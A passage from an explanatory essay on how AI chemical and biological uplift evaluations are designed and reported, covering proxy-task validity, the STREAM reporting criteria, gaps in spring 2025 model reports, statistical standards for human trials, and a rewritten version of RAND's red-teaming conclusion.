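That figure should not reassure anyone, because the same parameters would give a task with a similarity of zero a 68% chance of being valid. The paper presents the figure only as an illustration. The 14 numbers for mental demands, knowledge and resources are close in the two tasks, but the four for risk, including how easily others could detect the work, differ widely. A single index can therefore be high even when the tasks differ in the features that matter most, which is the weakness of Mill's way of counting resemblances.

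The proposal also gives two different standards for a valid substitute. In the main text, the harmless task should explain more than 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks. The appendix accepts a correlation of 0.25 between the uplift on the two tasks, which explains only about 6% of the variation (0.25 squared). A company could choose the weaker standard and still cite the proposal.

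Testing with substitutes is a sound idea despite these problems. Evaluators should test whether a substitute's results predict results elsewhere, publish the cases where they didn't, and say which steps of the dangerous task the substitute leaves out. Nobody can measure uplift on a real attack, so extending results from harmless tasks to the dangerous one will always depend on an argument about causes.

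### What a report has to state

STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed, has 28 criteria for tests of chemical and biological abilities. It covers fixed sets of questions and offers only preliminary guidance for trials with people. Its criteria measure how well a company describes a test, so a badly designed test could meet all of them. But several of its requirements apply directly to the problem of proxies.

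A report has to name the threat, including the type of attacker and the ability that would help them, and say how the test differs from real conditions. It should give the scores that would count as strong evidence for or against a dangerous ability, and say whether the company chose them before seeing the results. McCaslin and colleagues also ask what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion, and whether staff disagreed about it.

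Companies have often left out information that readers need to judge their test results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Seven of its criteria went unmet in all three, including the one on evidence that would have overturned the conclusion. For the Virology Capabilities Test, Google gave the margin of error but no human scores, and the other two companies did the reverse. A reader needs both to judge whether a model really did better than people.

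Evaluators who run trials with people should also describe how they recruited and paid participants and how much practice participants had with AI models. They also have to define the control group's "ordinary internet access". Search engines now include AI-written answers, and McCaslin and colleagues point out that this can expose the control group to the help the trial is meant to measure.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to state the population, task, setting and AI system to which a finding applies, and what evidence would be needed to extend it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* adds that researchers should base their measure of uplift on an explicit model of the risk. If the attacker in that model has a year and help from experts, a score from someone working alone at a desk for two days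 is a poor measure of uplift.

Besides listing limitations, a useful report would state the assumption that lets its result carry over, such as that paid students persist as long as the attackers in question, so that critics could dispute it. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because an explicit assumption invites criticism. The 2005 legal opinions on interrogation, for example, acknowledged that training differed from interrogation but used the training data anyway, without stating the assumption this required.

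#### How strong the evidence has to be

Proposed statistical standards conflict. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a strict significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, which reduces false alarms. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the usual 0.05 and want a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. The strict level suits the claim that a model helps people, but not a safety decision, because failing to reach 0.005 is no evidence that the model is harmless.

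Vaccaro and colleagues recommend supporting a claim of safety with an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within limits chosen in advance. Active Site's interval runs from about ten percentage points in favour of the control group to about seven in favour of the AI group. Only the end favouring the AI group matters for safety, so the trial could support a claim that the models added less than ten points, but not that they added less than five.

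The number of people a trial needs depends heavily on the smallest effect considered worrying. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example. If 6% of novices succeed without AI, detecting a rise to 30% with their recommended reliability would take about 60 people in each group, while detecting a rise to 12% would take about 585. A company could therefore run a small trial, meet the standard and still miss a doubling of the success rate. The company's report should explain why an increase smaller than the one the trial was designed to detect would be acceptable.

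#### Rewriting an overclaim

Walsh criticised RAND for announcing that language models did not increase the risk of a biological attack, when its experiment had compared only written plans. The evidence supports a longer and less reassuring sentence:

In one experiment, 12 teams made up mostly of researchers wrote plans for biological attacks, either with or without two language models from summer 2023. Experts graded the plans on a scale from 1 to 9 and found no clear difference. The models could have had any effect from lowering the average grade by 1.2 points to raising it by 0.8. Nobody tested whether any of the plans would work.
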